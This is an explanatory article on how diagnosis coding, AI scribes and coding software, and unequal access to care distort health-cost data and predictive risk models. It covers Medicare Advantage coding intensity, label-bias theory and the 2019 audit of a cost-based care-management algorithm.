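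MedPAC estimates that Medicare will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare, a difference of 14 percent. Most of the difference comes from favourable selection, the tendency of people who cost less than their scores predict to join private plans. MedPAC (2026) estimates this effect at roughly 11 percent. Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026) reports that MedPAC staff attributed about $22 billion of the total to coding intensity. That is around 4 percent of what traditional Medicare would have spent.

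The overall gap has narrowed from 21 percent in 2023. Healthcare Dive reports that MedPAC's researchers credit the narrowing to V28, the newer version of the HCC model, which CMS designed partly to limit the effect of coding intensity.

The insurers' side disputes the estimate. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. Some of the disagreement may come from how analysts separate coding from selection. An unnecessary diagnosis raises a member's predicted cost but not her actual cost, so in the data she looks just like a healthy person who chose a private plan. The MedPAC commission itself says it often cannot separate the causes with the available data. The evidence that private insurers record more diagnoses is strong, but the current size of the difference is uncertain.

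### Home assessments and chart reviews

Home assessments are one of the two main ways Medicare Advantage insurers add diagnoses beyond those that doctors put on claims. The insurer sends a nurse or other clinician to the member's home to ask about her history, look through her medicines and examine her. Because the visit is face to face, its diagnoses can count towards the risk score.

A home assessment could help someone like Denise. A visiting nurse might notice the numbness in her feet, and the insurer's records would then describe her illness more accurately. But if nobody arranges treatment, the visit would only add a diagnosis to her record and increase the payment the insurer receives.

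In a chart review, the insurer's staff, contractors or software read a member's medical records to find diagnoses that the doctor did not put on the claim. The insurer then sends CMS a supplementary record. Some of these records are unlinked, meaning they don't identify the visit at which a clinician made the diagnosis, so CMS cannot easily check whether the member received any care for the condition. Chart reviews can also remove mistaken codes, but insurers earn more from adding codes.

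In January 2026, CMS proposed to exclude diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews from risk scores, starting in 2027. The final policy, published in April, kept the exclusion but made an exception for members who had switched insurers.

Congress had already required CMS to lower Medicare Advantage scores to account for the difference in coding. CMS subtracts 5.9 percent from every score. This is the legal minimum, and CMS has kept to it although it may subtract more.

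The same percentage applies to every insurer, however it codes. Using the two ends of Geruso and Layton's range:

Scores 6 percent too high: 1.06 × 0.941 ≈ 1.00

Scores 16 percent too high: 1.16 × 0.941 ≈ 1.09

The first insurer ends up about even, and the second still receives 9 percent too much. An insurer that coded exactly as doctors do in traditional Medicare would lose 5.9 percent, which gives it a reason to start looking for more diagnoses. The deduction also corrects only payments, so the extra codes remain in the data, and a researcher who trains a model on them will see no sign of the deduction.

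### Software that writes notes and suggests codes

Searching charts by hand is slow and expensive, but AI tools can now do much of it. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two kinds of tool. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. A coding tool reads the record, including the note, and suggests codes for a human coder to review. Some newer tools assign the codes themselves.

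Scribes and coding tools can both lengthen the list of diagnoses. A patient may mention numb feet in passing during an appointment about her blood pressure. A hurried doctor would leave that out of the note, but a scribe may include it, and the coding tool can then suggest a diagnosis of nerve damage.

GAO reports that 28 percent of clinicians in an American Medical Association survey used AI for notes or coding in 2026, up from 21 percent in 2024. GAO found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy and called their effect on health spending uncertain.

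*Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, by the analytics company Trilliant Health, studied six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. It used insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 to calculate the share of office visits billed at the two highest levels.

| Health system | Established patients, 2018 | Established patients, 2024 | New patients, 2018 | New patients, 2024 |
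|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59.8% | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.8% |
| B | 40.9% | 52.7% | 42.9% | 57.6% |
| C | 65.3% | 72.9% | 60.5% | 80.0% |
| D | 50.4% | 60.2% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| E | 56.6% | 64.6% | 47.5% | 67.0% |
| F | 47.8% | 57.7% | 43.7% | 60.2% |

The increases are large, but the study had no comparison group of health systems without scribes. Trilliant Health's earlier work found that coding was rising everywhere, with the share of doctors' office visits billed as 99214 going from 38.5 percent in 2018 to 45.0 percent in 2023. The period also begins years before most doctors had an AI scribe. In 2021, new rules let doctors choose the billing level by the complexity of their decisions or by total time, with less weight on the history and physical examination. High-level visits continued to increase between 2021 and 2024 for nearly every type of illness, so the rule change can't fully explain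 the rise, though doctors may have taken time to adapt.

Trilliant Health argues that doctors previously under-coded because their notes were incomplete or because they feared prosecution for overbilling. It considers fraud unlikely, since six unrelated organisations would have had to conspire. But health systems that face the same payment rules and buy similar software could all start coding borderline cases more generously without conspiring.

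The company also says scribes leave a digital record that auditors can check against the claim. That would help a great deal, but GAO notes that some tools may not keep the recordings or transcripts.

### What happened when San Francisco doctors adopted scribes

A. Jay Holmgren and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared 698 physicians who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not. They analysed nearly 1.2 million outpatient visits between January 2023 and April 2025 and measured physicians' output in relative value units, the points that Medicare gives each service to set its price.

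Physicians with scribes produced 1.81 more units a week than those without, an increase of 5.8 percent, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's prices. They also saw 0.80 more patients a week, an increase of only 2.8 percent, so the average number of units per visit must have risen by about 3 percent (1.058 / 1.028 ≈ 1.03).

The extra 3 percent could come from higher codes for the same work or from more services during the visit, and Holmgren said the study could not show which. Insurers did not reject a larger share of claims from physicians with scribes, so the bills met the insurers' standards. Their acceptance is weak evidence about illness, because an insurer can accept a bill without checking the patient's condition. The physicians chose to adopt the tool, and they all worked in one health system.

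The gain is small compared with what some vendors advertise. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) mention one vendor that promises hospitals an additional $13,000 per clinician a year from its AI scribe, and another that says its coding tool returns five dollars for each dollar spent.

### The insurers' estimate of $942 million

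Wennberg and colleagues used claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield companies, which insure people mainly through employers and have an interest in paying hospitals less. They studied admissions between April 2022 and March 2025 in DRGs with more than one severity level. To estimate how much coding added to spending, they compared actual spending with what the insurers would have spent if the share of complex admissions had stayed at its 2022–2023 level.

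Suppose a complex admission costs $14,000 and a simple one $10,000. If the complex share of 1,000 admissions rises from 50 to 55 percent, the estimated cost of coding is 50 × $4,000 = $200,000. The estimate would be the same if 50 more patients had really been sicker, so it depends on separate evidence that patients had not changed.

The best evidence came from maternity admissions. In hospitals where codes for anaemia after delivery had risen by at least 30 percent, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0 to 12.3 percent, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8 to 1.2 percent. In the other hospitals, the share with the code rose from 7.9 to 8.2 percent, and the share with a transfusion stayed at 1.1 percent.

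The hospitals with fast growth started far below the others. Almost half of their increase brought them up to where the others had begun, which fits the argument that they had previously under-coded. The rest of the increase took them well past that level.

Transfusion is also an incomplete test for anaemia. Doctors treat milder cases with iron, so a patient without a transfusion may still have been anaemic, although probably less severely. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that the analysis relied on the assumption that a woman with this diagnosis would normally need extra treatment such as a transfusion.

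One insurer audited charts at a hospital system where the anaemia code had risen from 2.9 to 23.5 percent of maternity admissions. Fewer than 20 percent of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia. This is the most direct evidence that many of the new codes were wrong, but the insurer picked an extreme case and did the audit itself.

In September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' national federation, published the larger estimate. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that a sharp rise in complex diagnoses added about $942 million to costs for the association's members between 2023 and 2025. About 70 percent of that came from secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia after major bowel surgery, that moved claims into higher-priced categories. The association again found more anaemia diagnoses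 without a matching increase in transfusions.

The association blames AI partly because more than 60 percent of hospital systems started using coding tools while complex coding grew. Neither analysis compares hospitals known to use a particular tool with hospitals known not to use it. The federation's Luke Chalker told CNBC that AI tools are one of several factors contributing to coding intensity. Its vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, conceded that some of the new codes may be correct but considered upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). The $942 million is therefore an estimate of the cost of more complex coding, and AI's share is unknown.

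### How hospitals and vendors reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) argues that hospital patients really are sicker. The population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler cases now go to outpatient clinics, so the patients who remain in hospital need more care. It also says that coding guidelines have changed and that human staff still check the codes.

As evidence, AHA cites a rise of about 5 percent between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But hospitals calculate that index from the DRGs on their claims, so it rises with coding intensity as well as with illness. Losing simpler cases to outpatient clinics could explain a gradual rise in complexity, but hardly why anaemia codes tripled at some maternity hospitals in three years while barely changing at others.

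Vendors say that their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). They profit when hospitals believe the tools will find missing revenue, but their argument may still be right. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University who studies hospital coding, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and had gone unrecorded, while others make no difference to the patient's care.

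AHA also accuses many insurers of describing their members as sick when CMS sets their payments, but as less sick when a hospital sends a bill. Some insurers automatically reduce the level of a claim without reading the medical record, a practice called downcoding. AHA points to Aetna's $117.7 million settlement of federal allegations in March 2026 and to a Massachusetts lawsuit that accuses UnitedHealthcare of defrauding the state's Medicaid programme. Trilliant Health notes that Kaiser Permanente, which runs both insurance plans and hospitals, agreed to pay $556 million to settle federal allegations of fraudulent coding in Medicare Advantage. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the allegations were true.

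### What happens to a model when a code changes its meaning

A predictive model is trained on how much illness or spending usually goes with a code, and it keeps using that relationship after coding practice has changed. In the maternity hospitals where anaemia codes rose fastest, the number of transfusions per 100 anaemia codes fell from about 20 in early 2022 to about 10 three years later. By then, the typical patient with the code was less ill, or perhaps had no anaemia at all.

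Suppose 1,000 people have bowel surgery at a hospital each year. Afterwards, 100 have severe anaemia and cost an average of $20,000 over the following year, 200 have mild anaemia and cost an average of $11,000, and 700 have none and cost an average of $10,000. At first, coders record only the severe cases. Then the hospital buys software that also finds every mild case.

| | Before the software | After the software |
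|---|---|---|
| Patients with an anaemia code | 100 | 300 |
| Their actual average spending | $20,000 | $14,000 |
| Prediction of a model trained before the change | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Predicted divided by actual spending | 1.00 | 1.43 |

The model was perfectly calibrated for patients with the code but now overestimates their spending by 43 percent, even though the patients and their treatment have not changed. Predicted spending for the whole hospital rises from $11.2 million to nearly $13.2 million.

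Training a new model on recent data would correct the average at this hospital, but not the differences between hospitals. Suppose a second hospital has identical patients but no coding software. In the two hospitals' combined records, 400 people have an anaemia code, and their spending averages $15,500. That is too high for the first hospital, where the actual average is $14,000, and much too low for the second, where it is $20,000.

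Suppose a care management programme has 100 places for people with this score. All 400 are tied, so it draws names at random. About 75 places will go to patients at the hospital with the software and 25 to patients at the other. Each hospital has 100 severely anaemic patients, but only about 25 of the 75 people chosen at the first will be severely anaemic, compared with all 25 at the second.

This error could affect the same patients who have poor access to care. GAO warns that hospitals and clinics with few resources may be unable to afford the new tools. Their patients would then have fewer recorded diagnoses than equally ill patients at richer hospitals, even if they had seen a doctor and had the right tests.

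Medicare's scores can have the same error, because the 2018 diagnoses behind the 2027 weights were recorded before most AI scribes existed. Each year, CMS corrects the average score to remove a general rise in coding. But it divides everyone's score by the same number, so the correction can't account for which codes have come to cover milder illness or which hospitals have started using them more freely.

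## What a model learns from visit counts, past spending and missing records

The number of claims can mislead a model even when every code on them is correct. Sick people see doctors often, but so do people with good insurance and a clinic nearby, so a long record can be a sign of illness, good access to care, or both. Researchers use the term "informed presence" to mean that having a record, or many records, is itself a clue to a person's health and access.

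Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared the amount of data in patients' records with how sick the patients were. They studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia at three affiliated hospitals, using a standard rating of overall health that doctors assign before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore study an unusually sick group.

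Informed presence can also make two diseases look related. Each visit is another chance to record asthma or diabetes, so people who visit often are more likely to have both codes. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* found a much stronger link between asthma and diabetes in young adults' health records than in health surveys. Corrections for this bias weakened the link, and one brought it close to the survey figures.

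Adjusting for the number of visits is not always right, however, because it may remove part of a real association between diseases. *Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss* compared women who had lost several pregnancies with other patients at two Californian medical centres. The women with pregnancy loss had a median of 31 visits at Stanford, compared with 14 for the other patients. At UCSF, the medians were 42.5 and 41. Adjusting for visits weakened the links between pregnancy loss and other diagnoses considerably at Stanford and only a little at UCSF. The researchers left the adjustment out of their main results because illness leads to visits, just as visits lead to diagnoses.

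### When no claim counts as no disease

Most claims datasets record a disease as 1 if the person has the required codes and 0 if not. As with Medicare's disease flags, a 0 can mean good health or an undiagnosed disease. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* warns that treating a missing diagnosis code as proof of health can bias a study.

In the earlier example, about 1 percent of people like Carol who had no code for nerve damage had the condition anyway, compared with about 5 percent of people like Denise. A model given only the 0 has to make the same prediction for both groups. Even if it were trained on everyone's true condition, its best prediction would be the average of about 3.2 percent, which is roughly three times the true rate for Carol's group and well below the rate for Denise's.

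A missing laboratory result raises a similar problem, but analysts can't enter 0 for it, because a cholesterol level of 0 would be absurd. They often fill in a plausible value and add a second feature that marks the result as missing. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, reviewed 36 articles on methods for using such gaps in prediction. Twenty-four of them added either such a marker or a summary of how often the measurement was taken.

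A marker for missing values can be very useful. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, gives the example of a family doctor who measures cholesterol only in patients who seem at risk of heart disease. A patient without a measurement then probably has a better outlook than one with a measurement, whatever the result. But this holds only if the doctor saw the patient and decided against the test, not if the patient couldn't get an appointment.

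Groenwold simulated what happens when the reasons for testing change. In an artificial population of 20,000 people, doctors tended to test those at higher risk, and about half the population had no test result. A model with a marker for missing results had a 0.70 chance of ranking a person who developed the disease above one who did not, compared with 0.66 for a model that had everyone's results. The model with the marker did better because the decision to test also reflected a risk factor that neither model included.

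The model did much worse in new populations with different testing habits. When doctors tested everyone, it overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average, because it had learned that people with a result were at high risk. When doctors tested a random half, its chance of ranking two people correctly dropped to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The data are invented, so the sizes of these effects don't apply to real clinics. But a real model could make the same mistake if it were trained in a city where doctors skip unnecessary tests and then used in a rural area where patients cannot get them.

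### What the time of a blood test reveals

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared the decision to order a laboratory test with the test's result as predictors of survival. They studied 272 kinds of test and 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and June 2006. They predicted whether each patient was alive three years after that period ended.

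After adjustment for age, sex and race, simply having had a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and for the other 22 they were more likely to survive. The 22 included cholesterol tests and the PSA test for prostate cancer, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups.

The white blood cell count, which can rise with an infection and fall during cancer treatment, shows how much the timing matters:

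| Result and timing | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too low, at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Too high, at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Too low, at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
| Too high, at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal blood test result at 4 am did worse than patients with an abnormal one at 4 pm. Doctors rarely take blood in the middle of the night, or twice in one day, unless they are worried about the patient. Many of the patients tested at night were in hospital, but being in hospital explained only part of the pattern.

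The researchers then compared models that used a test's result with models that used its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test. They could do this for 210 tests, which had enough patients with two consecutive measurements. For 36 of these, neither kind of model predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. For 118 of the other 174 (68 percent), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

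Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple to compare the two kinds of information. A doctor would consider many other facts, so the study does not show that timing matters more than test results in a full assessment of a patient. The records also came from only two hospitals and are two decades old. Some blood measurements naturally vary over the day, which might explain a little of the hour's predictive power.

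Claims record the date of a test but not the hour or result, so a claims model can use the weekday and the gap between tests. Agniel and colleagues suggest that researchers could use short gaps to guess which results were abnormal.

### Why sinusitis can predict stroke

The Boston hospitals learned of deaths mainly from a federal register, so a death could be recorded without a doctor's visit, but a stroke diagnosis depends on one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, point out that health data contain errors in both the features and the label. In their example, the features that predicted stroke included sinusitis, colon cancer screening and accidental injury.

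A blocked nose or a colonoscopy in someone's records is a sign that they go to the doctor, though neither causes a stroke. A severe stroke usually brings anyone to hospital, but a mild one may cause only a brief spell of numbness or slurred speech. Someone who sees a doctor about a blocked nose will probably also see one about the numbness, and may be diagnosed with a stroke. Another person may have the same stroke, wait for the numbness to pass and never get a diagnosis code.

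Accidental injury is a less clear case, because frail people fall more often and may also be more likely to have a stroke. A feature can reflect both illness and heavy use of care, and you can't tell from its weight in the model how much it reflects each.

Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, use the stroke example to explain how a model can perform worse for people who use little care. They note that Black patients and poorer patients in the United States tend to have worse access to care, so such a model could underestimate their risk in particular.

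They also examined four models that hospitals use to predict readmission: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and one from the Johns Hopkins ACG system. All four combine clinical information with a patient's past use of care to predict readmission, which is itself a use of care. None of the studies that had tested these models in new places reported whether the models worked equally well for Black and White patients.

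### How a shared error makes a model look accurate

Suppose 2,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of having a disease. Half see a doctor often and half rarely. Doctors record 90 percent of cases in the first group and 50 percent in the second.

| | Frequent visitors | Rare visitors |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| People with a recorded diagnosis | 90 | 50 |

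The number of visits doesn't help find the disease here, because both groups are equally ill. If an analyst picks one person with the disease and one without it, ranking them by visit count has a 0.50 chance of putting them in the right order. The chance rises to 0.58 if the analyst instead picks one person with a recorded diagnosis and one without. Because models are usually tested against recorded diagnoses, the visit count would appear to predict the disease.

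The same thing happens with spending or any other measure of use. Suppose a person's use of care each year is the sum of need and access, that access stays the same from one year to the next, and that it has nothing to do with need. The covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, is then:

Cov(use this year, use next year) = Cov(need this year, need next year) + Var(access)

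Cov(use this year, need next year) = Cov(need this year, need next year)

Var(access) measures how much access varies between people. As this extra term grows, this year's use becomes a better predictor of next year's use, but not of next year's need.

Analysts usually check for false patterns by testing a model on patients it did not learn from. This check catches coincidences, which won't recur in new patients, but it misses patterns caused by access to care, because access affects the new patients' features and labels in the same way. A larger dataset would only let the model estimate the misleading relationship more precisely.

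### When a model does better without a feature

A feature that improves a model's predictions of a proxy label can worsen its predictions of the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) proved in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. This can happen when there is label bias, which is systematic error that arises because the label differs from the outcome of interest, and differs more for some people than for others. The result matters because analysts often give a model every feature they have, assuming that a useless one will do no harm.

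Their theorem compares two models. Let Y be the true outcome, such as illness, and Y′ the proxy, such as a recorded diagnosis. Let X be the features the analyst will certainly use and Z the features in doubt. The simple model predicts the average Y′ among people with the same X, and the complex model predicts it among people with the same X and Z. The analyst trains both on the proxy but wants to know how well they predict the true outcome.

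The measure of error is the mean squared error: the average of the squared differences between predictions and true outcomes. The theorem gives the difference between the two models' errors:

Error of complex model − error of simple model = E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(complex prediction, Y | X)]

E means an average over everyone, and the vertical bar means "among people with the same". The difference between the first two terms measures how much Z changes the predictions, and it is never negative. The last term depends on whether those changes go in the right direction. If people who get higher predictions because of Z are healthier than others with the same X, the covariance is negative, so the last term adds to the error and the complex model is worse.

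A corollary gives a simpler rule for a single feature, Z. An analyst should drop Z if, among people with the same other features, it is correlated with the proxy but is either correlated with the true outcome in the opposite direction or, on average, uncorrelated with it.

The corollary requires the complex model to be linear in Z:

Complex prediction = f(X) + c × Z

Here f can be any function of the other features, but c must be a constant, so one more unit of Z changes everyone's prediction by the same amount. The condition would fail if an extra visit raised the prediction much more for a young man than for an old one. The analyst would then have to use the theorem, which has no such requirement.

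The rule is also hard to apply in practice. The analyst can calculate the correlation between Z and the proxy because the data contain both, but calculating the correlation between Z and the true outcome requires an independent measurement of illness or an assumption about it.

None of this applies to purely random errors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also proved that extra features generally help, as analysts expect, if the proxy equals the true outcome plus independent noise.

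### A worked example with two groups

Suppose half of a population has good access to care and half has poor access. People with poor access are more likely to have a disease but less likely to have it recorded. The chances of having it recorded are the same as Carol's and Denise's.

| | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 10% | 15% |
| Share of cases recorded | 90% | 50% |
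| Have a recorded diagnosis | 9% | 7.5% |
| Prediction of a model that sees access | 9% | 7.5% |
| Prediction of a model that ignores access | 8.25% | 8.25% |

The model that uses access as an input predicts recorded diagnoses perfectly for each group, so it would pass a calibration test. But it rates the healthier group as sicker. The model without that input gives both groups the same prediction, so it avoids this error.

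Both models have some squared error that nobody could avoid, because even a perfect estimate of 10 percent doesn't reveal which individuals have the disease. Beyond that, the error comes from the gap between each group's prediction and its true rate:

Sees access: [(0.10 − 0.09)² + (0.15 − 0.075)²] / 2 ≈ 0.00286

Ignores access: [(0.10 − 0.0825)² + (0.15 − 0.0825)²] / 2 ≈ 0.00243

The theorem gives the same difference between the two errors. With no features other than access, its first two terms come to 0.0075², or about 0.00006. The covariance between the predictions and the true outcome is −0.0001875, and subtracting twice that adds about 0.00038, for a total of 0.00043. The linearity condition also holds, because access takes only two values and there are no other features for its effect to depend on.

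The unavoidable error is much larger, about 0.109, so the model that includes access is less than half a percent worse overall. An analyst might not notice such a small difference, but it matters when the model is used to assign care. Suppose each group has 10,000 people and a care management programme has 10,000 places. Using the model that includes access, every place would go to the good-access group, and the programme would reach 1,000 people with the disease. The other model allows only a random draw, which would reach about 1,250. A ranking by true risk would reach 1,500.

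Leaving out access is therefore better than using it here, but still far from good. Both models also underestimate the disease in both groups because they learned from records that miss many cases, and leaving out access doesn't restore those cases.

### Equal records, unequal need

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues began with policing, where the proxy is arrest and the true outcome is crime. Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on crime, he has probably committed fewer offences than the other man, because the police catch a larger share of his offences. He is still more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses his neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for him, but wrongly implies that he will commit more crime.

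The same reasoning applies to health spending. If Denise and another patient both cost their insurer $3,000 last year, and the other patient lives beside a clinic, Denise is probably the sicker of the two, because she had to be quite ill to run up the same bills despite the distance. But she may well cost less next year. Among patients with equal past spending, poor access then predicts more need but less future spending. Under the corollary, an analyst should leave access out in this situation.

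This depends on how strongly the feature is related to the true outcome. The researchers tested this with data on 25,918 felony cases from an American county. The data recorded later arrests but not later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the place of arrest improved predictions when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere. Including it improved predictions when they assumed that these people were more likely to reoffend by a large enough margin. The arrest data could not show which assumption was right.

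### A test with patients' records

For health care, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could compare predictions with a measure of illness. They used data that Obermeyer's team had released after its 2019 audit to train two models to predict patients' future medical costs. The complex model used 150 features, including current health, past spending, age, sex and race. The simple model used only the 128 that described current health.

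The researchers then ranked patients by each model's predictions, as a care management programme would. A patient counted as high-need if the following year's data showed at least three chronic diseases. However many places the programme had, the 128-feature model found more high-need patients than the 150-feature model. It also selected more Black patients.

Once a model knows a patient's diagnoses, past spending probably adds little about illness. Much of what it does add is about how much care the patient gets for a given illness, which depends on access, prices and habit. That information helps predict future costs but can shift places in a care program away from sicker patients who spend less.

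To protect confidentiality, Obermeyer's team released synthetic data that approximate the patterns in the original records. The test therefore used data modeled on one group of patients, and the size of the benefit might differ in the real records.

The researchers also removed all 22 features together, so the comparison can't show whether past spending, race, age or sex did the most harm. Age is closely related to chronic disease, and a different model might do better by keeping it. The measure of need also depended on access to care, because it counted a disease only once it had been diagnosed. That probably made the test too lenient on both models, since neither was penalized for missing people with undiagnosed illness.

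### When records of use improve predictions

Visit counts and test orders are sometimes worth including in a model. In the Boston study, the timing of tests improved predictions of survival for most tests, and death is an outcome that does not depend on a doctor's diagnosis. A nurse or doctor who orders a blood count at 4 am has seen the patient's colour, breathing and pain, so the order reflects a judgement based on signs that the record may not describe.

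Intensive care is another good setting for such features. Sisk and colleagues show two patients from an American intensive care database. The patient whose blood sugar was measured far more often also had higher and much less stable blood sugar. Both patients were already in hospital with staff around them, so the number of measurements mainly reflected how ill they were. Across a whole country, where some people live beside a hospital and others have no insurance, the number of measurements reflects access to care far more than it does in intensive care.

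Sisk and colleagues recommend that researchers consider using these patterns for prediction, but warn that a model may fail in a hospital that takes measurements for different reasons. Their advice does not contradict the theorem of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, because they focus on patterns in the features and leave aside missing outcomes.

Use of care can also improve predictions when the label is biased, if the bias is not too large. Suppose clinics in the worked example recorded 70 percent of cases in the poor-access group instead of 50 percent. The recorded disease rate there would rise to 10.5 percent, above the other group's 9 percent, and a model that uses access would rank the groups correctly. Its avoidable error would be about 0.00106, compared with 0.00138 for a model that does not use access. The ranking reverses if clinics record less than 60 percent of cases in the poor-access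 group, the level at which both groups have the same recorded rate.

But ranking the groups correctly does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose instead that 12 percent of people with good access and 11 percent of people with poor access have the disease, and that the chances of it being recorded are again 90 and 50 percent. The recorded rates are then 10.8 and 5.5 percent. A model that includes access correctly rates the first group as sicker, but it predicts a gap of 5.3 percentage points when the true gap is 1. Its avoidable error is 0.00158, compared with 0.00115 for a model that ignores access. With two equal groups and no other features, including access raises the squared error whenever the recorded gap is more than twice the true one.

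In that case, a programme that only needs to rank patients would do slightly better with the model that includes access to care, but a doctor who tells patients their chance of having the disease would do better with the model that leaves it out.

### Models that read a whole medical history

Dropping a feature is easy when visits and spending each have their own column in the data, but much harder in newer models that process a person's medical history as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words, and predict the next event. Even if an analyst deletes the total number of visits, the length of the sequence and the gaps between events still reveal how often the person received care.

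Delphi-2M, which Artem Shmatko and colleagues described in Nature in 2025, is a model of this type. It estimates a person's risk of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a British research project that follows volunteers, then tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it.

Shmatko and colleagues looked for biases the model had learned from its data, including biases caused by the source of the records. UK Biobank combines hospital records with other sources, such as family doctors' records and participants' own reports. The model gave higher risks of septicaemia, a blood infection that mostly appears in hospital records, to people whose earlier diagnoses also came from hospitals. Some of this difference may be real, since people who have been in hospital are often sicker, but it also partly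 reflects which records a person has.

The Danish test is weaker evidence about access. Denmark, like Britain, has public health care for everyone, and the outcomes were again mostly diagnoses that somebody had to record. A stricter test would compare the predictions with illness that researchers measured themselves, as the Oregon researchers did with blood tests, in people with good and poor access.

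## The 2019 audit of an algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

Hospital records allow part of that stricter test, because they contain blood pressure readings and laboratory results that claims leave out. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared such records with the scores that a commercial algorithm had given the same patients. The hospital used these scores to choose people for care management. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because the algorithm predicted how much patients would cost, not how ill they would be.

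The researchers set out to study the effects of care management programmes and noticed the problem during routine checks of the hospital's data, according to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019). Outsiders can rarely audit a commercial algorithm, because companies keep the details secret. These researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its label, its scores and the patients' later health and spending. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing the analysis. Their results describe the tool as one hospital used it between 2013 and 2015.

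### The hospital and its algorithm

All the patients had a primary care doctor at a large academic hospital and were covered by risk-based contracts. Such contracts pass some of the financial risk for patients' care from an insurer to the hospital, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. This gave the hospital a financial reason to prevent expensive illness. The main comparison included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, based on the race they had reported to the hospital. Everyone had insurance, 71 percent through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare.

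Each year, the algorithm used data from a patient's claims for the previous year: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical spending in the current year.

The hospital then ranked patients by score and automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for its care management programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw extra information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them.

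The Black patients were slightly younger than the White patients but had 58 percent more active chronic conditions, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20. Their care cost only 12 percent more, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. The algorithm gave the two groups similar average scores, at the 52nd percentile for Black patients and the 50th for White patients.

### One score, two calibration tests

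Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score's calibration by race, first for spending and then for health. A score R is calibrated across the two groups for an outcome Y if:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same outcome on average. Mullainathan, in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, applies this test to health because the hospital treats people with the same score alike, so they should have the same needs.

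| Outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending that year | At the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 | 3% |
| Spending that year | In the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | 4% |
| Active chronic conditions | At the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 | 26% |

The algorithm did well on the first test. An analyst who checked only its cost predictions, as insurers normally do, would have found almost no difference between Black and White patients. On the second test, Black patients at the threshold for automatic identification had, on average, one more chronic condition than White patients at the same threshold.

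Clinical measurements showed the same pattern. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had more severe kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies, not deaths at this hospital, to estimate that the blood pressure difference would mean a 7.6 percent difference in death rates and the blood sugar difference a 30 percent one.

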